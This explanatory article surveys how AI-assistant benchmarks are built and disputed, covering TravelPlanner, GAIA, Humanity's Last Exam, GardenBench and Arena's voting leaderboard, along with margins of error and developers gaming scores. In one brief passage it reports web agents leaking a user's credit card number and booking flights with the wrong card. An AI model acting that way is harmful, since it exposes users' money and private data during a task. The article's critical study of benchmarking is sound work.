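# Community benchmarks for the usefulness of AI assistants, and how researchers can run them together

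## What a benchmark for an AI assistant is

An AI assistant is a general-purpose program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers or carries out requests made in ordinary language. It is useful to the extent that it helps people do what they want to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Companies sell their assistants as useful and cite benchmark scores when they release a new one, but an assistant can score well without helping anyone much. Researchers outside these companies have therefore built their own benchmarks, which they share with one another.

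### From a request to a test item

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a three-day trip for two people from Chicago to New Orleans, on a budget of $1,700, in lodgings that accept dogs. A friend could judge the reply by reading it, but a benchmark must apply the same judgement to a thousand such requests and to every assistant. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind, and newer work such as *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) still uses its scoring rules.

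To write each prompt, Xie and colleagues drew cities and dates at random, added constraints, and had the language model GPT-4 phrase the result as a traveller's request. The assistant may use six search tools, which cover cities, distances, flights, restaurants, attractions and places to stay. The tools search a frozen database of nearly four million records instead of the live web, so every assistant gets the same flights at the same prices. The assistant has 30 steps to deliver a plan.

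Any itinerary counts as correct if it meets all the constraints that apply. Five of the 13 kinds of constraint come from the request: budget, house rules, room type, cuisine and means of transport. The other eight are common sense. For example, each day's activities must be in the city where the traveller is that day, and no restaurant may appear twice. Twenty graduate students wrote plans for the requests to make sure that each request had at least one solution. The researchers then reset each budget based on the cost of the student's plan, leaving little money to spare.

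The grader is a script that takes the plan in a structured form and checks the constraints one by one. The main score, the final pass rate, is the share of plans that meet every constraint. A planner that met each of 13 constraints 95% of the time, independently, would pass on only about half its plans. GPT-4's final pass rate in 2024 was 0.6%.

Two pieces of software affect the score. The harness gives a model the test questions and records its answers. The scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and so makes it an agent. The choice of scaffold can greatly change the score, so a benchmark that uses one measures the model and scaffold together. On requests with five or more constraints, *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports a pass rate of 36.8% for its own scaffold, which divides the planning among several agents, and 2.1% for ReAct, a simpler scaffold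 in which a model alternates between reasoning and using a tool.

TravelPlanner has 1,225 requests. Developers may study 45 of them with worked plans and check their progress on another 180. The remaining 1,000 are a held-out test, a set of questions kept from developers so that nobody can fit a system to them. For TravelPlanner, the organisers withhold the grading data, and developers submit their plans to an official server. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores on such a test.

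### The margin around a score

A score also depends on which questions happened to be in the test. Let *s* be the share of questions a system gets right and *n* the number of questions. If the questions are independent draws from a large pool of similar ones, each is like the toss of a coin that lands on "correct" with probability *s*. One toss has variance *s*(1 − *s*), the average of *n* tosses has variance *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*, and the standard error is the square root of that:

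SE = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* )

For a system that scores 80% on 400 questions, this gives √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as wide, about 4 points, so the score is compatible with anything from 76% to 84% on the whole pool. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions. If another system scored 83% on a different 400 questions, that would not show it is better, because the margin on the difference between the two scores is about 5.5 points. Comparing the systems question by question on the same set usually narrows that margin.

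Recent travel benchmarks are small enough for this to matter. In *TREK* (2026), the best agent tested, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible plan on 46.2% of 533 solvable tasks, with a margin of error of a little over 4 points either way. That margin reflects only chance in which tasks were selected. Adding more tasks would not show whether they measure the quality their makers say they measure, which researchers call construct validity.

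### The common task method

Benchmarks took hold in AI partly because funders had stopped trusting researchers. In a 1969 letter, John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, wrote that speech recognition attracted money by "deceit" and "glamour" and produced no sure knowledge. The letter halted most American work in the field, according to *Fred Jelinek* (2010), the linguist Mark Liberman's obituary of the man who led IBM's speech research. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s, it needed to convince sceptics, so it adopted the practice Jelinek's group already followed of comparing algorithms numerically on fixed data.

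The result was the common task method, in which all groups work on the same data and a neutral party scores their results. Liberman (2018) describes it in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*. The organisers publish a detailed task definition and the scoring software at the start. They give every group the same training data but withhold the final test data until the evaluation. Afterwards the groups must explain their methods to the sponsor and to each other.

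In the first DARPA test, in March 1987, systems had to transcribe spoken questions about naval ships, such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" (Jelinek, 2009, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*). *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes a contest between two schools of thought. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that picks the most probable words given the sound. Linguists had derided this method as "dumb engineering", but BBN won narrowly. The following year, five more teams took part, and the statistical approach won decisively.

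The 1987 result looks less reliable in the surviving test documents than in this account. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987), written at the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), let each contractor use its own scoring software. The two sites also transcribed different recordings. According to *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1988), BBN reported on 100 sentences from four speakers, with a system trained on each speaker's voice. Carnegie Mellon reported about a month later on a different 100, from ten speakers. The only sentences both sites used were a set of 90 that three visitors read aloud at each site. By the formula above, a system that gets half of 100 sentences right has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so chance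 could have affected the scores considerably. By June 1988 the Bureau had supplied standard scoring software and chosen one set of 300 sentences for all systems, so the later result deserves more weight.

Researchers grumbled at first, and one compared the tests to being back in first grade. But the scoring code was public, so they could also test themselves, and Liberman says that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon running one every hour. Some groups joined without funding, just to take part. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a different account, in which the 1987 result helped bring on 25 years of declining interest and funding. Liberman, and Koch and Peterson, blame the collapse in funding on earlier promises and credit the tests with helping to revive it. Their account is better supported, because Liberman knew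 the programme at first hand and Koch and Peterson interviewed people who took part.

The second turning point came in image recognition. According to Princeton Engineering, by 2010 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had compiled ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled images, with graduate students and many paid online workers. A yearly contest to classify such images ran from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers, beat the previous best result by about nine percentage points. Neural networks were out of favour at the time, and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), doubts that the field would have accepted them so soon without "striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood".

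Koch and Peterson also argue that benchmarking helped narrow AI research to one approach, ever larger neural networks, because a field that rewards accuracy on shared datasets gives little credit to systems that are easy to understand or cheap to run. Neural networks did best on the benchmarks, but Koch and Peterson attribute much of their success to data and computing power.

### Why benchmarks worked, and Goodhart's law

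The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all the complaints about benchmarks but still thinks they drove progress. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test sets secret. Instead they put them on the internet, and thousands of teams spent years tuning their systems against them, which in theory should have made the results worthless.

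Hardt thinks benchmarks remained useful because model rankings held up much better than scores. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order of the models mostly stays the same. Researchers put this to a stringent test with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

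This is good evidence about image classifiers trained on the same data, but Hardt does not extend it to today's assistants. Developers train assistants on much of the internet, so outsiders don't know which ones have already trained on something like the test, and a worse model may score higher because it had more of that training. Assistants also do many kinds of tasks, and a ranking that combines many tasks is less stable. Adding a weak model to such a ranking can change the order at the top.

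Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, explains much of this worry. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A benchmark score may track quality well among systems built without the benchmark in mind. Once developers compete on the score, some of their work improves the system, but some improves only the score, which is often easier. Raising a score by means that do not raise the quality it stands for is called gaming.

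Developers can act in good faith and still be affected by this pressure. *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents* (2024) found what it calls "odd rules" in TravelPlanner's grading and explained them to its agents. It fairly gave the same help to the systems it compared them with. But the resulting pass rates partly reflect knowledge of the grader, which is no use to a traveller who is happy to eat twice at the same restaurant. Pallett had already warned in his 1987 test rules that heavy reuse of the test sentences amounts to training on them. Even without gaming, a benchmark can become saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best systems from one another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy.

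### Two meanings of "objective", and two disputes

People who want an objective test of AI assistants may want it to be repeatable, so that the result is the same whoever does the scoring, or independent, so that the developer of the system has no influence on the result. Liberman's description of the DARPA tests, an "objective evaluation metric applied by a neutral agent", includes both, but a test can have one without the other. A company that runs TravelPlanner's public script on its own assistant gets a repeatable score, but the company picked the scaffold and decides whether to publish. A panel of travellers with no tie to any company is independent, but another panel might well prefer a different plan.

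Much of the disagreement about benchmarks for assistants is about what should count as usefulness. Travel planning shows why the question is hard. The best agent in TREK gave plans that a person could physically carry out on 86.3% of tasks, but met all of the traveller's stated and unstated needs on only 50.7%. The 153 test conversations in *Trip+* (2026) include travellers whose circumstances change along the way, and a language model then simulates each trip minute by minute to score things like fatigue and strain on the budget. Agents often produced feasible plans that suited the traveller badly. But because the trips are simulated, even this benchmark doesn't measure how a plan works out for a real traveller. In *How Do You Measure AI?* (Communications of the ACM), Lydia Chilton, a computer scientist at Columbia University, makes the same complaint about emails. An assistant can write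 a cold email that looks good, she says, "but did that cold email get you the response you wanted?" Some researchers still prefer tasks with checkable answers, while others would count users' votes or have experts grade finished professional work. Others want to compare what people achieve with and without an assistant.

The other dispute is over who should own, run and pay for the tests. According to the same article, companies grade their own models and report the results. By contrast, DARPA paid for its tests, and a government laboratory with no competing system chose the test material. One proposal for assistants is an open commons, in which researchers share questions and code and anyone can check the scoring. Another is a permanent body modelled on TREC, NIST's long-running evaluation of search systems. In either case, the organizers would have to decide how much of the test to keep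 secret and what to do when a company objects to its score. The choice of measure also matters here because some measures cost much more than others. A script can grade a thousand travel plans for almost nothing, but comparing people working with and without an assistant requires participants, time and a sponsor, and the sponsor with the most money may be the company that sells the assistant.

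## The case for fixed tasks with checkable answers

Some researchers prefer tasks with one short answer that the organisers know in advance, because a few lines of code can score them and anyone who runs the code on the same reply gets the same result. A long report needs a judge, and judges cost money, differ in taste and may miss mistakes. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests general assistants on questions with short, checkable answers. The paper compares these questions to "proof of work" in cryptography, where a problem takes a lot of computing to solve but almost none to check. A GAIA question is easy for a person to understand but tedious to answer, and an assistant normally reaches the answer only by getting every step right.

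### How GAIA works

Mialon and colleagues, who worked at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT, wrote the first questions for GAIA and gave them as examples to paid annotators, who wrote more. Each question had to rest on a stable source, such as a Wikipedia page. The answer had to be a number or a few words, stay the same over time and not appear in plain text on the internet. The annotators also had to find the question "interesting", meaning that an assistant able to answer such questions would help them a lot. So taste affects which questions people write, but not how answers are scored.

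Two other annotators then answered each question independently. Of 623 draft questions, 68% passed as written, though only 47% of the hardest ones did. The team repaired or dropped the rest and ended up with 466 questions. Each question took about two hours of annotators' time, or more than 900 hours for the final set.

The questions come in three levels, based roughly on how much work the annotators needed to answer them. The 146 questions at Level 1 require up to five steps and at most one tool, such as a web browser. The 245 at Level 2 require about five to ten steps and several tools. The 75 at Level 3 may require any number of steps and tools.

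One Level 1 question asks how many patients actually enrolled in a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in people with acne, which ran from January to May 2018 and is listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The annotator found the website through a search engine, searched it for "h pylori acne" and narrowed the results to clinical trials. The annotator then opened the trial, checked the dates, switched to the table view and found an enrolment of 90. This took eight steps and eight minutes, so the limits that define the levels are loose. A second annotator also got 90.

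An assistant gets the same question and is told to end with a line containing only the answer, without units or commas. A script compares that line with the stored answer and allows small differences in format. On another question, for example, it accepted "$89706.00" when the stored answer was 89706.00. The script ignores the steps and gives no partial credit, so an assistant that found the right trial but copied the wrong figure would score zero, while one that guessed 90 would get full marks.

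In 2023 the annotators got 92% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 15%, even though the researchers picked its plugins by hand for each question. GPT-4 solved none of the Level 3 questions. That gap has since closed. An entry dated 3 June 2026 on GAIA's official leaderboard scored 93.36% on the roughly 300 questions whose answers are secret, including 87.76% at Level 3. The system, from CustomGPT.ai Research Lab, combines four models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The margin of error is nearly 3 points, so the result doesn't show that the system beats people. The leaderboard also lists only each entrant's best run. The organisers have closed their ranking on the public questions because it was "no longer informative".

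### What a score costs, and what the scaffold adds

Entrants to the official leaderboard use their own scaffolds, so it is hard to tell whether a high score comes from the model or the scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025) built a single harness that can run any agent on many benchmarks and records each model call and what it cost. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks, including GAIA and a small version of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

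On GAIA's 165 public questions, Claude Opus 4 came first with 64.8% (107 correct) at a cost of $666, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 64.2% (106 correct) at a cost of $122. Both used the same scaffold and a high reasoning setting, and each agent ran only once. The standard error of each score is about 3.7 points, which gives a margin of more than 7 points either way. Even in a question-by-question comparison, a net lead of one question is no evidence of a difference. According to the project's online table, *GAIA Benchmark*, the cheaper agent did better on the 26 hardest questions, with 15 right against 11, but chance could easily explain that too. On this evidence, the cheaper agent is the better choice for a buyer.

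Some developers now report these margins themselves. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a company's paper on its own agent, gives a score of 75.2% on the same 165 questions, with a range of 68.0% to 81.1%. The paper does not claim that the agent beats two rival products, which have reported scores of about 75.4% and 73.4%.

Differences between scaffolds are often much larger than this. Kapoor and colleagues ran several models in two scaffolds, their own general-purpose one and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research:

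| Model | General-purpose scaffold | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 64.2% ($122) | 35.8% ($114) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% ($273) | 57.6% ($1,686) |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 58.2% ($73) | 47.9% ($81) |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% ($74) | 50.3% ($110) |

Neither scaffold is better for every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores far higher than Claude Opus 4 in the first column and far lower in the second. Some of these gaps may come from technical faults. On three other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Asking the questions without worked examples clearly hasn't limited the influence of the test set-up on agents' results, although Mialon and colleagues had expected it to.

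A more careful experiment supports this. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) wrote down his predictions in advance and ran five newer models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. At Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% in the simple ReAct scaffold and 84% in one that splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. These scores leave out runs spoiled by a software fault at the model's provider. If those runs count as failures, the largest gap between scaffolds for Opus falls from 28 points to 14. ReAct also had a different set of tools, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole gap. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. At Level 2, Opus gained more than the two weaker Claude models, but GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points across scaffolds.

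Starace also calculated the cost per correct answer, which ranged from $0.23 to $1.20 at Level 2. The cheapest combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a scaffold that plans before acting, was also the most accurate, at 86%. Checkable tests cost almost nothing to score, but they can be expensive to run. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, a single run through GAIA's public questions cost between $8 and $1,686.

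One run is also weak evidence of whether an agent would succeed again. A later table from the same project, *Benchmark: GAIA*, rates agents on consistency over repeated runs as well as on accuracy. The most accurate agent got 79.2% of answers right and scored 0.75 for consistency, while another got 68.5% right and scored 0.81. Because every question has a fixed answer, repeated runs need no new judging.

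### Humanity's Last Exam and its wrong answers

GAIA's questions are easy to check because ordinary people can answer them. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the answers short while making the questions as hard as possible. Their organisations, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author.

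Contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models. A question went forward only if the models failed or, for multiple choice, did worse than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews and helped its contributor improve it. In a second round, organisers and reviewers approved the final set. The organisers scored answers with an AI judge, a language model that checked whether each answer matched the reference answer, even if one was written as a fraction and the other as a decimal. In early 2025 the best model tested scored 13.4%.

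The first filter also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong reference answers, and that models solve 80% of the others. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190, but keeps nearly all of the 50 bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% to about 21%. Expert reviewers then have to find the bad questions among sound ones that were selected for being hard.

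Later audits suggest many got through. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to one question about metal fatigue depends on the maximum number of load cycles assumed. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that picks it gets no credit.

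In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and models to check all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some questions were ambiguous or left out a condition, and the team marked a question as uncertain whenever it lacked the expertise to decide, so these figures don't show that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised set. Part of that rise may be circular, because models helped to flag errors and propose repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and so has an interest in how they score on such tests. The physics audit is a better guide to the rate of plain errors, but it covers only one subject.

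Phan and colleagues describe each answer as "unambiguous and easily verifiable", but they estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the reference answers, and with about 18% in a further check. The experts who disagree may be the ones who are wrong. But if about a sixth of the reference answers are wrong, a system that answered everything correctly would score only about 84%, and differences between systems near that level would mean little. After release, Phan and colleagues held a public review to collect corrections, and they now also maintain HLE-Rolling, a version they continue to update.

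Errors of this kind are common in benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found 2% to 42% of questions in widely used tests were invalid, depending on the test. The defenders can fairly answer that outsiders found the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions and answers are public. Nobody can audit a judge's overall impression in the same way. But a script applies a wrong answer as consistently as a right one, so a score can be wrong even if everyone who runs the test gets the same result.

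### A daily test for the public

Few people could say what a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would mean for them. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) is meant to be a benchmark everyone can understand. It has a little over 100 small tests in 11 groups. A model may have to name a bird in a photograph, find a title on a bookshelf, read a transit map or decode a word. It gets one try, without tools, and must give the exact expected answer within five minutes. A full run over 16 models costs about $50 and takes up to an hour, so most of the models can be tested daily. The results go on a public website.

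In the second half of August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. Models did well at naming birds but scored below 15% on the questions about bookshelves and wardrobes, which an owner could answer at a glance. These results are easier to understand than a score in graduate-level physics. A daily test could also reveal that a company has changed a model after its release without announcing it.

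A trial run from 20 to 28 July may have caught such a change. The results suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse within days, and OpenAI reported changes to the model on 29 July. The August results are weaker evidence. The leading models swapped places from day to day, which Cummins-Mburu and colleagues read as a sign that models may improve or get worse after release. But with about 100 tests, one answer changes a model's score by about a point, and models often answer the same question differently on different days. The team found no steady rise or fall for any model in August. The tests also cover everyday life unevenly, since few people need a cipher decoded or ask a model for its own technical name. The team keeps its questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents the public from checking the published results.

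### What checkable tasks leave out

People also ask assistants to draft letters, explain a diagnosis or help with a decision, and such requests have no single right answer. Critics therefore object that checkable tests miss most of what makes an assistant useful. Mialon and colleagues concede much of this. They write that real users ask vague questions, and that a useful assistant would respond by citing its sources or choosing the most trustworthy one. GAIA's questions are unnaturally detailed so that only one answer is possible. They are all in English, and none requires the assistant to book a meeting or post anything online.

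The scoring can also penalise habits that users like. *KAIJU* (2026) describes an agent that explains its answers and gives context, while GAIA accepts only a bare name, number or date. The agent scored 15.7% on 127 of the public questions. The answer format can't explain all of the low score, because the agent used GPT-4.1, which reached about 50% on the full public set in both of Kapoor and colleagues' scaffolds. *KAIJU* also cites the limits of the model and its tools.

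A right-or-wrong score also doesn't measure how bad a mistake was. Kapoor and colleagues note that tests of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card number. They had to analyse the logs to find that agents were booking flights with the wrong card.

The defenders reply that open-ended work depends on skills that can be checked. An assistant that can't find the enrolment figure for a trial can't be trusted to summarise the research on acne. This is a better reason to take low scores seriously than to be impressed by high ones, since an assistant may find every figure and still write a summary that nobody can use. Phan and colleagues similarly accept that a high score on their exam would show expert performance on closed questions, but not an ability to do research independently.

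Their other reply is that checkable tests can cover much more than they did in 2023. TravelPlanner already checks an open-ended plan against a list of constraints. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* ranks agents on tasks with unclear instructions, changing circumstances and time limits. *VideoGAIA* (2026) tests agents on questions that require them to watch videos and search the web, and the best scored 58.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 36.9%, well below the older Opus 4.6 at 48.0%, so a newer model isn't always better at a particular kind of task. These tests still need someone to write down the correct result in advance, which isn't possible for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence.

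## The case for letting users vote

The main argument for ranking assistants by users' votes is that users can usually tell which of two responses is better. Someone who asks for a letter of condolence, for example, knows what the letter is for and who will read it, and can judge each draft's tone, clarity and completeness together.

Users also bring new requests every day, so developers can't train a model on all the questions beforehand. Midha (2025) writes in *Investing in LMArena* that fixed benchmarks are "contaminated the moment they're published". Midha was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Arena, the company behind the best-known voting site. But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), who are among Arena's sharpest critics, agree in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that open-ended requests reflect real uses that multiple-choice tests miss, and that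 it is in principle harder to fit a model to a changing set of prompts.

They also checked how new the prompts are, using nearly 200,000 single-message conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models. Removing repeats shrank a month's prompts by about 20% on average, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. So most prompts are new, but a developer that has one month's prompts already has some of the next month's.

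### From a prompt to a rating

Arena began in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of LMSYS, a group of researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and four other universities. It later became LMArena and then Arena. A user types any request and gets replies from two models whose names the site hides. The user picks the better reply or declares a tie, and only then sees which models wrote them. Arena calls each comparison a battle. It discards the vote if a reply reveals which model wrote it.

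Ranking models by the share of battles they win would flatter any model that mostly met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each model a rating and assumes that the chance of winning a battle depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If model A leads model B by *D* points, then, leaving ties aside:

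P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

With a lead of 100 points, A should win about 64% of the votes, because 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56 and 1/1.56 is about 0.64. A lead of 200 points corresponds to 76%, and a lead of 17 points to only 52%. A computer finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. The ratings of two models can be compared even if they have never been paired in a battle. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A leads C by 200 points and should beat it in 76% of battles.

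Each rating has a margin of error. For a model that meets evenly matched opponents, Singh and colleagues put the standard error at about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000, which gives 95% margins of about ±22 and ±12 points. Arena's published policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard, and most models have more. Arena has also accounted for these margins in its rankings, so that models whose ratings are too close to tell apart can share a rank.

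### What the rating assumes

The method works only if the published votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. The battles must also connect all the models, directly or through common opponents. If one group of models never met the rest, no calculation could place the two groups on the same scale.

Predicting how A would do against C from their battles with B also requires conditions to stay the same. Suppose B beat C when most users asked for help with English essays, and A beat B after most users had switched to Russian. The votes would then be little help in predicting how A and C would compare on either task. On Arena, Russian prompts did rise, from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, according to Singh and colleagues.

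Even with perfect sampling, the rating describes the preferences of the people who vote. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's users lean towards software developers. They cite a set of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. Most conversations therefore probably end without a vote, even allowing for those with a single model, which offered nothing to vote on. Voters may want different things from other users.

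### The charges in *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In April 2025 Singh and colleagues accused Arena of running the leaderboard in ways that broke these assumptions and favoured large companies. Their data covered 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and that they began the study after noticing that one Cohere model seemed to appear less often than its rivals. Their interest in the result is a reason to check their inferences carefully, but much of their evidence comes from Arena's own public records.

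The most damaging finding was about private tests. Arena let companies enter unreleased models under code names, see how they scored, and publish only the one they preferred. To find out which companies were doing this, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard leading up to its Llama 4 release, Google had ten and Amazon seven. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Models don't always identify their maker correctly, and some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, but Arena didn't dispute the count in its reply.

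The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta, but adds that the company with 27 variants then published a model that took second place. That model was different from the one Meta had released for download. In an April 2025 statement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, Arena described the ranked model as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and blamed Meta for not making this clear. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its rules. The ranking didn't show how good the downloadable model was, although users had really voted for the customized one.

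The site also gave some companies more data than others. A developer whose model takes part through its own online service sees every prompt that users send to the model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all such data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in about 34% of the battles collected, while the peak for any model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%. These peaks come from samples of 100 to about 150 battles a day, so they are a poor guide to the usual gap.

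Older models also dropped out of Arena's battles. By the spring of 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included about 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source ones and 80% of proprietary ones, so open models were only somewhat more affected. To see how retirement could affect a ranking, the researchers simulated four models on two kinds of task. One model was poor at the first task and good at the second. When they retired it just before the second task became common, the order of all four models changed. In another simulation, too few links between models put several of them in the wrong order. Because the researchers chose the win rates and the missing links themselves, the simulations show that retirement can distort a ranking but don't measure how much it distorted Arena's.

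The last experiment tested whether Arena's data helps a developer score well. The researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena conversations in their training data, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

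Singh and colleagues read this as evidence of overfitting, meaning that the model improved on Arena's prompts without improving in general. The gain on ArenaHard is too large to be chance, but the comparison with MMLU doesn't establish that it came from overfitting. Training on real users' requests could also make a model better at handling other people's requests, and a multiple-choice exam wouldn't detect that. A new set of open-ended requests from people who don't use Arena would have been a better test.

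### Why the best of many scores is too high

Private testing inflates a rating even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten variants with the same true rating of 1,200, and chance in the votes scatters their measured ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points. The developer publishes only the highest rating. Each variant has a 93.3% chance of scoring below 1,215, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. The published rating is therefore more than 15 points too high about half the time.

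The average excess is also about 15 points. In general:

average of the best rating = true rating + σ × *m*(*N*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured ratings, and *m*(*N*) is the average of the highest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. This average is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for 50. Singh and colleagues use a simpler approximation, which gives 21 points instead of 15 for ten variants. A model with a 15-point lead wins only 52% of battles, but the lead can move it up several places where models have similar ratings.

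Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered the same small Cohere model twice under different code names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the margins of error, each about 20 points or a little more, overlap. Arena is right, since the margin of error on the difference is about 30 points. But a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher of two scores, so the paper's critics and defenders can both cite the result.

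Arena also disputed the researchers' claim that pre-release testing could add 100 points, because the figure came from a simulation with a spread the researchers had picked themselves. The revised paper puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box still gives the old figure. Arena estimates the gain at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. For identical variants, the formula above gives about 14 points, so Arena is roughly right about the part that is due to chance. That part is greatest at launch, when companies announce their scores, and falls by half if another 3,000 votes come in after release and count equally.

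The 50-point figure is larger because it is based on the assumption that the variants really differ. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the votes add an error of 6, about nine-tenths of the winner's expected lead over the average variant is real, and more votes won't remove it. Singh and colleagues still object because a company that enters many variants can overtake a company that enters only one, even if the second company's models are better on average. Arena answers that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That defence is reasonable if users get the winning model, but in the Llama 4 case they got a different one.

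### The rest of Arena's reply, and its rules now

Arena answered the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer may test as many models as the site has room for, and that large companies enter more because they build more. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had run no private tests before their study, and they saw none from academic laboratories. Arena also denied having an "unstated policy", since it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests the published rules hadn't made this clear.

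The argument over data shares was partly about definitions. Arena complained that the researchers put open models' share of the data at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The lower figure counted only models under standard open-source licences, not open-weight models such as Llama. In the revised paper the two groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. This explains some of the imbalance, but it also means that leading developers collect more data they can use to stay ahead.

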